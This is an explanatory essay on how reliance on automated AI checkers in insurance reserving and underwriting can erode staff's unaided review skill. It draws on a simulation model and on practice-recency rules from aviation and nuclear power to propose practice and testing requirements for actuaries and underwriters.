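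How a learner uses AI also matters. Gan and Gan describe a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin on people learning a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. AI assistance could affect how much they learned, and the results varied with how they used it. This suggests that a complete ban on AI in training would be too crude. A trainee who asks AI why chain-ladder fails when payments slow down may learn more than one who asks it for the reserve, though the experiment was about programming and didn't test this. It also measured how much people learned about something new, so it can't show whether experienced people lose skills over the years.

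Practice designed to build a skill needs a test of that skill, but trainers often measure something easier. In 2026, Winston Taylor ran a three-day programme of workshops, coaching and team challenges for 28 students about to start law school. The students rated the programme very highly. They also assessed their own skills and reported significant gains in six of the eight surveyed, most of all in client service and handling feedback.

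### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Organizations may let their checking ability decline even when nobody is careless. Gan and Gan show how this can happen, using a mathematical model of an organization that relies on both an automated checker and its own staff to catch one kind of error. At an insurer, the checker could be a system that examines every reserving memo before an actuary does.

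The model measures the ability to tell flawed work from sound work by d′, the index from signal detection theory, and assumes that the squares of d′ from independent sources add up:

d′² = 0.25 + human skill + the checker's contribution

The 0.25 is what people without training for the task can achieve. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the weakest of three checkers contributes 2.25 and the strongest contributes 16. The false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

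The organization with the weakest checker chooses to keep a human skill of 5.12. Its staff and checker together have a d′² of 7.62 and catch 86.8% of errors. If skill fell to 0.48, they would catch only about 53%, so the extra skill adds 34 percentage points. With the strongest checker, staff with a skill of 0.48 and the checker together already catch 99.3% of errors. Raising skill to 5.12 adds only about half a point, so human skill makes almost no difference to the result while that checker is working.

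Maintaining skill also costs money. Some skill fades in each period unless practice or training replaces it, and practice means doing by hand some work that the machine could do faster. The organization knows that skill will fade and that the checker will sometimes fail, and it chooses the amount of practice and training that minimizes the cost of maintaining skill plus the harm from missed errors. If the checker is strong enough, the last hour of practice prevents too few errors to justify its cost, so the organization cuts practice one hour after another.

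After a long period in which the checker has worked well, it fails:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | When it first fails | One period later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 71.5% |

The organization with the strongest checker performs best while the checker works, but by far the worst on the day it fails. Its staff then catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people untrained in the task would catch. The organization starts retraining them immediately and has nearly caught up after ten periods.

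These percentages come from a simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, so they are not estimates of failure rates in real organizations. The simulation shows that the effect can happen and roughly how it works, but an insurer would have to measure its own staff to find out how large the effect is there.

The organization's choice is also reasonable if it cares only about the average. Over a long history that includes checker failures, an organization with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, while one with the weakest misses 15.0%. During failures, the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%. Insurers have good reason to consider those periods separately, because the same event can disable the checker and distort the reserve. For example, a new claims system could change how quickly the insurer pays, creating a pattern the AI checker has never seen. The simulation assumes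 that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, and Gan and Gan acknowledge that an organization relying on this assumption would keep too little skill if the assumption were wrong.

### How far to trust the model

The model also treats human skill and the checker as substitutes, so more of one makes the other less valuable. This seems right for a checker that finds the missing 1.1 factor, which the actuary would otherwise have found herself. It may be wrong for one that only highlights unusual accident years, because its output is more useful to an actuary who can interpret it. Even within the model, the two are sure to be substitutes only if the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. Below that, skill and a better checker can make each other more valuable when detection is poor.

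The model also leaves out automation bias and assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed. An outage is obvious, but a language model that starts missing a new kind of error keeps producing tidy reports, and retraining can't begin until somebody notices. Gan and Gan therefore recommend testing the checker alone on new cases from current work, so that a fall in its score reveals the failure.

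Real organizations may have less incentive to keep their staff skilled than the one in the illustration, which bears all the harm from its mistakes. If an insurer wrongly refuses a valid claim and the customer doesn't appeal, for example, the customer bears the loss. In a version of the simulation with the intermediate checker and an organization that bears only 30% of the harm, staff catch 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. This gives regulators a reason to take an interest, since an insurer acting in its own financial interest would maintain too little skill among its staff.

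Planning to retrain people if the AI fails isn't enough, as Gan and Gan show with a simple calculation. Suppose skill fades by 10% a period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. An organization that starts with exactly the skill it needs, 1, falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the first trainees can help. To avoid falling below 1, it has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 37% more skill than the task requires, unless it has already started training people or can bring in qualified help quickly.

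No study has yet tested the full sequence, in which a better tool leads to less practice and less practice leads to worse unaided checking. Gan and Gan propose a study that would track work records and test the same people repeatedly. For now, the closest evidence comes from colonoscopy and from pilots, and each covers only part of the sequence.

### Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

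Airlines faced this problem long before language models. Gan and Gan cite simulator research by Casner and colleagues (2014), in which pilots who relied on automation kept their ability to control the aircraft by hand better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. An earlier review by Arthur and colleagues similarly found that unused skills fade faster for mental tasks and tasks that need accuracy than for physical ones. Checking a reserve is entirely mental and needs accuracy, so without practice an actuary's ability to do it probably fades faster than a pilot's ability to control an aircraft by hand.

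Long experience may not do much to preserve a reviewer's ability to check AI's work. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that recent practice predicted how well pilots flew a precise manual approach better than total flying experience did. Better pilots may choose to fly by hand more often, so this doesn't prove that practice caused the difference. Still, an insurer that chooses its reviewers by years in the job may do better to consider how recently they have practiced.

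US regulators require recent practice in both aviation and nuclear power. To fly a type of aircraft, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type within the past 90 days. To keep an active licence, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning. Every year, operators also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

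The reactor rule is the more useful model for insurers because it combines a minimum amount of work, a test, practice on rare events and a supervised return for operators who fall below the minimum. The minimum would not be enough by itself, because an operator could meet it by sitting through seven quiet shifts.

Aviation also shows how a practice policy can fail. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training because it had seen more handling errors. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency could not easily determine how often pilots flew by hand and had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation stayed proficient without it. An insurer that encourages actuaries to stay in practice without recording what they do would have the same problem.

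### What a rule for actuaries or underwriters would have to specify

A rule for insurance would first have to name the errors that staff must be able to catch. "Reserving skill" is too broad to test, but noticing a missing development factor and recognizing when slower payments make the chain-ladder method unreliable are both specific enough. Someone could easily manage the first but not the second.

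The rule would then have to define unaided work. An actuary working without AI should presumably still have her spreadsheet, the ledger and a phone, since she would have them if the AI system actually failed. It is harder to decide whether she should have the system's earlier memos, because she could copy last quarter's factors from one and might complete the exercise without choosing any herself.

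The amount of practice can't simply follow the 90-day rule. An underwriter may see dozens of applications a week, but a reserving actuary who works quarterly does only four valuations a year. Her practice requirement could be based on lines of business instead. If an insurer has eight lines and its actuaries estimate two of them by hand each quarter, before seeing the AI's figures, every line gets an independent estimate once a year. These estimates would also check the AI system, which makes the extra work easier to justify.

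For underwriters, the time required is easier to estimate. If an underwriter handles 40 applications a week and assesses two of them without AI, at an extra hour each, that takes about 5% of a 40-hour week. Someone else should choose the two at random, because a busy underwriter would naturally pick simple ones. The underwriter should then compare her decisions with the AI's and look into any differences. Otherwise she could repeat the same mistake every week and still meet the rule.

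Reviewers need separate exercises for rare problems, as reactor operators do. Two random applications a week may not include an unusual endorsement for years. Insurers could use seeded memos for these exercises and for an annual test. According to Gan and Gan, a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases can distinguish a team that catches half of the errors from one that catches 90%, but it can't reliably detect how much skill a team loses in one period.

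The rule should also apply to roles, because a department can have plenty of reviewers and still lack the one it needs. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, had this problem when submissions rose by almost 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh up conflicting reviews, rose by only 32%, so each had about 14 submissions to handle instead of fewer than 12. An insurer could train many juniors to match figures to the ledger and still have only one person who can decide whether the chain-ladder method suits the data. If that person leaves, the department's average test score will hardly change, even though nobody left can make that decision.

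Anyone who falls below the minimum needs a way to requalify. This could be a period of supervised work, modelled on the reactor rule, during which a colleague would sign the reserve. A small insurer may have no such colleague, so the rule would have to allow an outside actuary to do it. New recruits need a separate rule, because a practice minimum preserves a skill that they don't yet have. They might, for example, have to complete a set number of reserves by hand and pass a test before signing one drafted by AI.

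The strongest objection is that some skills aren't worth preserving, such as using the commutation functions that actuarial exams tested for too long. Gan and Gan accept that an organization may need few or no people in reserve if it has a second, independent checker or can safely wait until the first one is working again. A second language model may not be independent, because it may share the first one's mistakes. An underwriter can often delay a quote for a day, but a reserving actuary with a fixed reporting date usually can't wait, so the case for a practice rule is stronger in reserving than in routine underwriting.

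Such a rule need not be very expensive. In the simulation, the organization with the strongest checker would pay about 15% more than its lowest possible cost to guarantee that its staff would catch at least half of all errors during any failure. The other two would pay nothing extra, because they already kept enough skill. The 15% depends on the chosen parameters, so it isn't reliable enough to use in a budget. An insurer could get a better estimate by having its actuaries prepare one quarter's reserves without AI, recording the hours, and comparing the errors they catch with those they catch in a normal quarter.
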